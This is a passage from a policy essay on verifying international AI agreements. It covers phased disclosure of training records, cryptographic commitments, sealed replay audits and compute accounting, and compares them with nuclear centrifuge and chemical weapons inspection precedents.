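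American politics makes such a discussion difficult. Mahmood, who testified to a House committee in April 2026, described China's progress as increasingly the product of a state-backed campaign to steal American technology. A legislator who believes this is unlikely to consider disclosing more in return for payment. Even proposals friendly to verification often aim to preserve the American lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends developing technology to verify agreements between rivals, but also extending the lead over China to gain time and leverage. The version of the list from IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the government's AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

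According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project gives its own plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. He would start instead with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse. Export-control relief is reversible because a government can restore the controls. Opening a training run to inspection is harder to reverse, because the other side can't unlearn what it has seen.

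## Phased disclosure

Disclosing a training recipe to a rival can't be undone, but a developer may be able to delay disclosure until the recipe is out of date. Under phased disclosure, the developer commits to its records at once and opens them later or in steps. It could open them after a fixed delay, when its secrets are less useful to rivals. It could open a few at first and more as it came to trust the other side, which would limit the damage if the agreement collapsed. Or it could show inspectors very little unless a first check raised doubts, so they would never see inside most honest runs.

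### Committing now and opening later

Delaying disclosure without a commitment would mostly help developers who cheat, because they could use the time to rewrite their records. If a developer has already handed over a fingerprint of its records, any later change will show when it discloses them.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2018) describes a scheme of this kind for North Korea. The United States wanted a full list of nuclear sites and weapons early in the talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would be used to choose targets if the talks failed. Under the scheme, North Korea would draw up the whole list but hand over only a fingerprint of it, short enough to write on a piece of paper. The list would have a separate entry for each of about 151,000 grid points on the map, roughly a mile apart,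 even where there was nothing to declare. North Korea could therefore open one entry without revealing anything about the others.

The entries also have layers. The outer layer might give the type of site and contain a fingerprint that fixes the contents of a second layer, which lists the warheads and missiles. North Korea could open that second layer just before an inspection. Each entry includes a random number from the other side, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving the number. A training record could be layered the same way, with the dates and number of chips on the outside, then the code and settings, then the weights and data.

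Inspectors can also use the sealed list to look for omissions. If the United States suspected a particular site, North Korea could prove whether the list included it, and only an unlisted site would need a special inspection. Similarly, an inspector who suspected that a data centre had run a large job in March could find out whether the developer had declared one, but not what the job was.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which presents a system for checking companies that fine-tune models for clients, points out that a provider can seal a false record as easily as a genuine one. Only the replay exposes the false record. The developer also has to commit early and often, because if it commits only at the end of a long run, it has the whole run to invent a record.

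### How long the leader would have to wait

In the worked example, the leader refuses inspection because it would lose 6 in secrecy and gain only 4 in assurance. Suppose the value of its secrets halves every six months, as rivals find the same methods or better ones replace them, and that delay does not reduce the value of the assurance. If the records are opened after *t* months, the secrecy loss is 6 × 2^(−*t*/6), which falls to 4 after about 3.5 months. The leader would accept an inspection that opened its records after that point.

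Assurance probably loses value over time too. If its value halves every 12 months, the leader has to wait about 7 months before the loss from revealing its secrets falls below the benefit. If it halves every 3 months, the loss exceeds the benefit however long the leader waits. In that case, the leader's net benefit falls from −2 to about −2.25 over the first two and a half months, then rises towards zero as both the secrets and the assurance become worthless.

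In general, if the secrecy cost starts at *C* and halves every *a* months, and the benefit starts at a smaller *B* and halves every *b* months, the leader accepts after

log₂(*C*/*B*) / (1/*a* − 1/*b*) months.

Delay helps only if *a* is smaller than *b*, meaning that secrets lose value faster than information about compliance does.

The leader and follower would also disagree about how long the delay should be. With half-lives of 6 and 12 months, the leader breaks even with a 7-month delay but does best with a delay of about 19 months, when its net benefit is 0.67. The follower has so little to hide that it always prefers to open the records sooner. Its net benefit is 3.4 with no delay, 2.4 at 7 months and 1.3 at 19 months.

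### How fast secrets and assurance age

The best available clue to how long secrets last is how soon followers match the leaders' models. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted that the average lag of four months for open-weight models had widened slightly since October 2025. The lag varies by subject and by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily.

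These lags are a rough guide to the half-life of a secret, and they could understate or overstate it. A follower can match a score without discovering the method behind it, and learning that method could still save the follower compute. The lags are also measured between releases, whereas a developer would commit to its records during training, perhaps months before release. On the other hand, a recipe may lose well over half its value by the time a follower has an equally good model. Some secrets also last much longer than others. A recipe for filtering data may be obsolete within a year, but a new architecture could stay useful for several model generations, and an old training record would still reveal it.

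Leaders could show how fast they think their secrets lose value by what they agree to disclose later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that information had a half-life of six months, it would lose three quarters of its value in a year, and Anthropic should then be fairly willing to restore it. A refusal would suggest that the secrets last longer or that the company had other reasons for the cuts. The US patent office publishes most applications after 18 months, and the same delay would leave the information with an eighth of its value.

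There is less evidence about how fast assurance ages, though capabilities are clearly advancing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete with 50 percent success is doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, although the task lengths could be wrong by more than a factor of two. If the trend continues, models will handle tasks about twice as long after a delay of 3.5 months, and nearly four times as long after 7 months.

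The last column of the table shows what would happen if a doubling in task length halved the value of knowing whether a rival complied, though it doesn't necessarily do so.

| Value of secrets halves every | Wait if the benefit stays fixed | Wait if the benefit halves every 12 months | Wait if the benefit halves every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 months | 2.3 months | 10.5 months |
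| 4 months | 2.3 months | 3.5 months | No delay works |
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 7 months | No delay works |
| 10 months | 5.8 months | 35 months | No delay works |

Even in the one case in the last column where a delay works, the assurance would be worth only about 0.5 by the time the leader accepted. Faster progress makes a secret obsolete sooner, but it also makes late news about a rival less useful, so it gives no reason to expect delay to become more attractive. The results are also very sensitive to the inputs. If the benefit halves every 12 months, a leader whose secrets have a half-life of 4 months needs to wait only 3.5 months, while one whose secrets have a half-life of 10 months would wait almost three years.

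### When detection comes too late

The half-life of a report's benefit depends on the treaty's rule. If the treaty requires developers to spend part of their compute on safety research, a seven-month-old report still shows whether a rival keeps its word, and the rival can make up any shortfall. If the treaty bans a model as too dangerous, a report is useful mainly before the model exists. Daley writes that discovering a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". The other side can punish the developer but can't be sure of finding every copy.

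Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days and inspectors open each day's records 3.5 months later. They would see the first day's records about two weeks after the run ended.

Coe and Vaynman's condition for keeping an arms agreement shows how a delay weakens deterrence. In the earlier example, a secret attempt had a 20 percent chance of succeeding before the other side could react, and the agreement needed a 37.5 percent chance of detection. If a delay raised the chance of success to 30 percent, the required chance of detection would rise to 71 percent. If the chance of success exceeded about 37 percent, even detecting every unfinished attempt wouldn't be enough. The delay would also make detection less likely.

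Daley therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and graduated penalties, such as closer inspection or suspended market access. Baker and colleagues estimate that, for most methods, checking several times as often costs several times as much. Developers could submit declarations every few months or every few days, but saving a few hours would hardly matter if governments then took days to decide what to do. Faster checks also put the leader at a disadvantage by exposing newer secrets.

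One compromise is to delay replay and use quick checks that reveal little, such as chip counts and power readings, for violations that governments must stop early. This would work reasonably well for a limit on the size of training runs, but badly for rules about data or safety work, which depend on replay.

### Opening more as trust grows

A leader that would refuse to open all its records at once may agree to open them in steps. Suppose it divides its records into four equal parts, each with an expected loss from leaks of 1.5 and a benefit of 1. If its estimates don't change, opening all four parts leaves it at −2, the same as opening them at once. But if the first step goes well and the leader halves its estimate of the chance of a leak, the expected loss on each later step falls to 0.75. The leader then loses 0.5 on the first step and gains 0.25 on each of the other three, for a total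 of +0.25. If the first step goes badly, it can stop and keep the remaining records secret.

However, an uneventful first step is weak evidence that the inspectors are trustworthy. Leaks are hard to notice, and a rival that wanted the best methods would have good reason to behave well until the leader opened the records containing them.

The two sides would also disagree about where to start. Philippe and colleagues note that the United States would gain more confidence from choosing sites at random, while North Korea might prefer to begin with sites that are already known or less sensitive. A leading AI developer would probably begin with its oldest and least interesting training runs. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes letting each side choose, at agreed intervals, which of the other's commitments to examine and ask for particular details, such as a warhead's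 location. This is less risky for the inspector because every commitment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded event complied with the treaty. Such proofs are not yet practical for large training runs.

Phased disclosure can be fair in total but unfair in the order of its steps. If the rule covers a whole run, both sides may get no real assurance until the fourth step. A follower that quit after the third would have lost only 0.45 in secrecy, while the leader would have lost 4.5 and learned nothing it could rely on. The Soviet Union objected to the opposite problem in the Baruch Plan, whose stages gave the leader its benefits first. Steps are safer when each gives both sides some assurance, which is the idea behind "action for action" in the North Korean talks.

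Either side may also quit to avoid being caught. Under a rolling delay of seven months, a cheat could start a forbidden run and leave the agreement just before the first incriminating records came due. Its rival would suspect the reason but would have lost seven months. To prevent this, a neutral custodian could hold the records in encrypted form and open them if their owner left. But phased disclosure appeals to the leader because it offers protection if the agreement collapses, and the leader would lose that protection under this arrangement.

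### Opening more when a check raises doubt

Baker and colleagues describe how an inspector could respond to an ambiguous result. The inspector would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those used in arms control. If doubts remained, it could sample the suspicious runs or data centres more heavily. It could then ask for tests that reveal more than pass or fail, and for permission for people to look at the developer's declarations, starting with the developer's own employees. As a last resort, inspectors would read the code themselves. In an emergency, they might demand that the developer switch off its chips during the investigation.

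This approach puts most of the risk of a leak on developers whose records look wrong. Suppose the first check has a 5 percent chance of leaking the leader's secrets and a full investigation adds 50 percentage points. A leak still loses the leader 30 units (three months at 10 units each). The highest false rejection rate that Nguyen and colleagues measured was 4.4 percent. If that share of inspections of honest developers leads to a full investigation, the leader's expected loss is 30 × (0.05 + 0.044 × 0.5), or about 2.2. This is less than the benefit of 4, so the leader accepts.

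But a leader may have many runs to declare. With ten runs, the chance of at least one false alarm is 36 percent. If one full investigation is enough to expose the leader's methods, its expected loss rises to about 7 and it refuses. To get the leader to accept, the inspectors would need a false-alarm rate below about 1.8 percent per run. They would also need strict rules about what counts as an alarm, because a follower acting as inspector could otherwise invent doubts to see more.

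A system that escalates only on suspicion can also miss a careful cheat. Xia and colleagues tested a related method in which the auditor uses reported statistics to decide which training steps to replay. When they altered the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, 9 of 15 altered steps fell in the group that the auditor checks most heavily. When they skipped updates, only 1 of 15 did. They then compared the method with choosing steps at random, using enough checks to have a 90 percent chance of selecting an altered step. The method cut auditing time by 49 and 67 percent in two tests with altered learning rates, but took 38 percent longer in a test where none of the skipped updates looked unusual. Inspectors would therefore still need to replay some segments that look normal.

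### Records that outlive the inspection

Phased disclosure requires someone to keep the records. Replay needs the training data, which may include medical files or state secrets, and Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the risk by storing such data for only a short time, perhaps days. A seven-month delay would increase the risk by keeping the data much longer. It would also leave more records for future AI systems to analyse, a danger that Daley raised. Inspectors might welcome this, because a cheat would have to fool both current and future software.

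The fingerprints can also become less secure over time. Philippe and colleagues point out that a weakness in the underlying mathematics might let a developer substitute a false record that matches an old fingerprint, or let a rival work out what a fingerprint conceals. They suggest combining several methods, including one chosen by each side, so that the commitment stays secure as long as at least one of them does. If a method came under suspicion, the parties could make new commitments.

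The simplest protection is to keep fewer segments of the training run. In the system built by Nguyen and colleagues, the trainer keeps only the segments drawn for replay and deletes the rest. A developer could do the same and still delay showing inspectors the segments it kept. For a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, the starting and final weights of 299 segments would take up about 600 terabytes, while a million checkpoints would take up a million terabytes. But if one of the 299 segments failed its replay months later, the inspectors couldn't check the neighbouring segments to see whether the failure was an accident, because those segments would have been deleted.

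## Limiting replay to segments that teach a follower little

Delaying disclosure treats every segment alike, although some contain valuable methods and others almost none. The parties could instead agree to sort segments by content. Inspectors would openly replay those that would teach a follower little, and either skip the rest or handle them more carefully.

A follower-safe segment is one whose replay would teach a follower little. Whether a segment qualifies depends partly on the follower, because the nearest rival may already have worked out a method that a developer two years behind would still learn from.

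The worked example gives a rough limit on how much the openly replayed segments can teach the follower. The leader values assurance about its rival at 4 units. If inspectors replay the sensitive segments in a sealed machine that has a 5 percent chance of leaking three months' worth of secrets, the leader's expected loss is 1.5 units. The openly replayed segments could then teach the follower up to 2.5 units' worth, or about a week of progress, before the leader would do better to refuse. At the pace of progress used earlier, a week corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 5 percent, which a single good trick in a segment wrongly classed as safe could exceed.

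### Four test cases

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is the easiest case if the developer uses published methods. A follower that has read the same papers would learn little from the code. The weights are more sensitive, because a late segment contains a nearly finished model. Inspectors could read the code while the weights stayed in the machine, or choose early segments for open replay.

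A developer that publishes its weights and detailed technical reports, as several Chinese companies have, would have many segments that teach a follower little. OpenAI and Google, which scored zero for openness about basic facts such as model size and architecture, would probably have fewer. Under this rule, inspectors could therefore replay the least at some of the leading developers.

A run one generation old is harder to classify, because some of its secrets will be out of date and others won't. To tell which, the developer could compare the old code with its current code. Anything it still uses and hasn't published isn't safe to show.

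A new stage of reinforcement learning would clearly teach a follower too much to be replayed under this limit. The secrets are the choice of tasks, the scoring rules and the knowledge that the combination works, all of which could fit in short files. Outsiders also have good reason to check this stage, as METR has agreed to do at OpenAI.

The last case is a segment whose code is public but whose data mix is secret. Suppose 20 percent of the training documents are computer programs and the developer has shuffled them evenly through the run. If one segment contains 10,000 documents, an inspector who reads them can estimate that share to within about 0.8 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. One open segment therefore reveals the mix for the whole run, so replaying fewer segments does little to protect it. It is better to divide the record so that inspectors read the code and only the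 machine reads the data.

### Who decides what is safe

The leader knows which of its methods are secret, but has a motive to claim that more of them are. A neutral inspector has no such motive but doesn't know what the follower has discovered privately. Asking the follower wouldn't help, because the inspector would have to describe a method to ask whether the follower already used it, and a follower that wanted to see more could say yes.

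A public standard would avoid this problem by counting a segment as follower-safe only if the developer could cite a published paper or open code for each important method in it. Some methods the follower had found on its own would stay sealed unnecessarily, but this would waste only some time on the sealed machine. False claims of secrecy do much more harm if sensitive segments escape inspection altogether, because a developer could then hide forbidden work by calling it secret.

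Even an honest list of exemptions shows where the secrets are. If a leader exempts segments 7,001 to 9,000 of a 10,000-segment run, the follower learns that something new begins about 70 percent of the way through and takes up a fifth of the run. Soviet engineers drew similar conclusions from the omissions in the Smyth Report.

Keeping the list confidential wouldn't help much if inspectors could see which segments went to the sealed machine. The 300 random draws would be about 33 segments apart on average, so inspectors could work out quite accurately where the new stage began.

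The leader could make it harder to tell which segments hold secrets by also sealing some that teach a follower little, or by sealing everything. Sealing everything protects secrets best, but open segments let inspectors look for the cause when a replay fails. Inspectors can also use open segments to test the sealed machine, by checking that it reaches the right verdict on segments they have already examined themselves.

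### When nobody checks the exempt part

Suppose a developer misdeclares 100 of the 10,000 segments in a run. If inspectors replay 300 segments drawn at random from the whole run, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the false ones. But if the developer may exempt 20 percent of the segments from replay and includes all 100 false ones, that chance is zero, however many of the other 8,000 segments inspectors replay.

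Sealed checks in the exempt part solve this problem. The earlier sampling formula still applies, now using the false segments' share of the exempt part. If 100 of 2,000 exempt segments are false, that share is 5 percent, and 50 replays have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one. Concentrating the false segments in a smaller exempt part makes them easier to find. If the developer could exempt only 500 segments and put the same 100 false ones there, 14 replays would give a 95 percent chance.

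Inspectors don't need extra replays if they draw the original 300 from the whole run, ignoring the exemptions. About 60 will fall in the exempt part and go to the sealed machine, and the chance of detection stays at about 95 percent wherever the developer has put the false segments. Exempt segments should therefore still be checked, but under stricter handling.

The leader should want sealed checks of the remaining segments too if inspections are reciprocal, because a rule that left its secrets unchecked would also let the follower hide a forbidden run in its own unchecked segments. Suppose openly replaying the safe segments causes the leader a loss of 1, and leaving the rest unchecked reduces the value of its assurance about the follower to 0. The leader's net is then −1. If sealed checks restore that value to 4 and add an expected loss of 1.5, its net is 4 − 1 − 1.5 = +1.5.

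A known gap in inspections can be dangerous. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, early inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system.

### Ways to check the exempt part

Two of the four main remedies examine the sensitive segments themselves. The other two limit how much computing could hide among them.

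| Remedy | What it does | What a follower might learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed replay with a yes-or-no result | Finds false records and any violations that software can recognise | Almost nothing, if the machine is secure | Both sides must trust the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that training followed rules written into the proof | The architecture and training objective, in some systems | Too slow for frontier training |
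| Cap on exempt compute | Limits how much forbidden work could hide | An upper limit on the size of the secret stage | A small share of a huge run is still a lot |
| Accounting for total compute | Finds chip time that the declared work doesn't explain | Capacity and timing | Doesn't show what the chips were computing |

Sealed replay fits the problem best, but software must catch tricks such as code that copies in prepared weights, because a person can't read suspicious code as they could in an open segment. Baker and colleagues leave this problem open. MIRI's design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring for security, though MIRI would switch to zero-knowledge proofs if they became practical.

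A yes-or-no result also protects secrets only if inspectors can't change the question. If they could ask anything about the data mix, ten questions that each halved the remaining range would reveal the share of computer programs to within about 0.1 percentage points. But if they ask only whether each of 60 segments matches its record and obeys the agreed rules, and all 60 pass, the follower learns almost nothing about the recipe. The two sides should therefore agree on the tests before the developer commits to its records.

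The research on minimal disclosure that Daley cites measured this kind of leakage in six narrow tasks and also reduced it. A similar method might work for a sealed replay that answers one fixed question, since that is also a narrow task. But Daley also wants tests of what inspectors could learn from repeated queries and from combining the answers with other data. For replay, the testers should include people who know the follower's methods well, since they can best judge what the follower could learn from the answers.

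A zero-knowledge proof could cover only the sensitive part of a segment. The system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) suits a developer whose code is public but whose data mix is secret. It hides the training examples, their order and the intermediate calculations. The auditor sees fingerprints, agreed budgets and proof that the data met the policy. If a rule limits export-controlled data, for instance, the developer can reveal a rough count of the affected examples without identifying them.

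Xia and colleagues put the time to prove one step in this system at 17 to 31 seconds, so a 1,000-step segment would take about five to nine hours. That is tolerable for a few segments, but the system covers only light fine-tuning, and full training of a frontier model would be far more demanding.

A proof that hides the data may still reveal the objective, meaning the quantity that training tries to improve. In the system built by Liang and colleagues, the auditor knows the declared architecture and objective. The usual pretraining objective is widely known, but the objective of a new reinforcement learning stage may be what the developer most wants to hide.

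A cap on exempt compute needs to be an absolute number, because even a small percentage of a large run can be a lot of compute. If a run were as large as Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, a 20 percent exemption would cover 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times as many as Moonshot used for all of Kimi K2 Thinking. A tight cap avoids this but forces the leader to choose which secrets to protect, and it may be too small for a developer that uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning.

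Compute accounting could confirm that the exempt work used no more chip time than the developer declared. Power meters alone are a poor way to do this. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) found that, in the worst case, they could rule out only hidden computing larger than 1.16 times the declared capacity. With replay and other restrictions, that threshold fell to 0.059 times. A cluster able to perform 10²⁶ operations during an inspection period could still hide 5.9 × 10²⁴, somewhat more than it took to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Because the lower threshold depends partly on replay, accounting can supplement sealed checks but not replace them.

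### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

Nuclear inspectors faced much the same choice in the early 1980s. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium for power stations, but an operator can rearrange them to make material for bombs. The centrifuges are linked in groups called cascades. An inspector in the cascade hall can look for forbidden changes, but also sees valuable technology. The owners had good reason to worry about leaks, because in the 1970s A. Q. Khan had taken centrifuge designs to Pakistan from the Dutch part of Urenco, a European enrichment company.

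The Hexapartite Safeguards Project brought together the countries developing centrifuges and the international inspectors who would check them. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (1981), an American contribution to the project, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues studied a plant planned for Portsmouth, Ohio. They found that frequent access to the cascade floor would provide most of the relevant information but could also expose the most technology.

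The team considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures and reduced them to ten strategies. If inspectors carried radiation detectors around the cascades, they would need to enter between once a week and once a month. If they installed fixed monitors there, they might need to enter only once a quarter or once a year. They could also watch from the roof or through openings in the wall. This would require little or no routine access, but they might still have to go inside occasionally to confirm that nothing had changed. These estimates were preliminary, and the team had not yet established that any of the strategies would work.

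Gordon and colleagues rejected having plant employees carry cameras along a route the inspectors chose, because an employee could misrepresent where the camera was or what it was filming. Inspectors who let a developer run a replay on its own hardware would have to guard against a similar trick.

In 1983 the project settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access". Inspectors at the plant could ask without warning to enter the cascade hall, and the operator had to let them in within two hours. That was long enough to cover sensitive equipment but too short to undo a large rearrangement of the pipes. For plants up to a certain size, inspectors would make 4 to 12 such visits a year. If an operator needed two months to make bomb material, and any visit in that time would expose the work, 12 randomly timed visits a year would have an 89 percent chance of catching the operator, and 4 would have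 a 52 percent chance.

The arrangement limited access to the most sensitive area without closing it. The IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants*, published in 2019, continues this approach, recommending marked routes that let inspectors see the necessary pipes but keep the secret technology out of view. Sensitive design documents can stay at the plant, under both the agency's seals and the state's. Operators can also report stock changes to an electronic "mailbox" whose entries they can't alter later, and hold each cylinder for a set time in case inspectors choose to check it. This serves much the same purpose as committing to training records before a random draw.

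The standard safeguards agreement goes further and lets a state draw a special accounting boundary around a commercially sensitive step. Inspectors can then concentrate on measuring the uranium that enters and leaves. This works because the total amount of uranium doesn't change, so a shortage shows up in the accounts. AI inspectors could account for chip time in a similar way, but they can't tell from the data entering a segment what weights should come out. To check the weights, they have to repeat the training or obtain a proof.

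The centrifuge precedent is therefore more encouraging about rationed access than about secrecy. A visitor to a centrifuge hall sees casings and pipes, while some of the most valuable technology is inside the machines. A replay machine must receive the whole recipe, so a security failure could expose much more.

### Managed access to chemical plants

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opened for signature in 1993, went further than the centrifuge rules by letting a member that suspects a violation demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection. The inspected state can't refuse outright, but it can use "managed access" to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

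Managed access lets the inspected state remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. The state can also ask inspectors to choose a set number or percentage of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It can limit the chemical analysis of a sample to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present, so that inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. Choosing buildings at random closely resembles random draws from the exempt part, and limiting the analysis closely resembles a sealed replay with a yes-or-no result.

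A state that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern another way. It has up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country to admit them to the site, and in the meantime they can monitor vehicles leaving the site. This gives the state time to protect its secrets, but also gives the inspectors some chance of noticing if it removes evidence.

The main trade association of the American chemical industry helped develop the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and supported the treaty, whereas drug companies opposed routine visits under the proposed biological weapons protocol. Companies with valuable processes may therefore accept inspection if they help write the rules. A real accusation against a powerful state would be a harder test. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so inspectors have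 practised managed access mainly in mock inspections.

The United States, which had the world's largest chemical industry, also gave itself exemptions. Its 1998 law implementing the treaty forbids inspectors to send samples to foreign laboratories and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. An AI agreement could probably accommodate a rule like the first by keeping the sealed machine in the developer's country, guarded by inspectors from both sides. A rule like the second would let a government block the replay of segments after inspectors had randomly chosen them.
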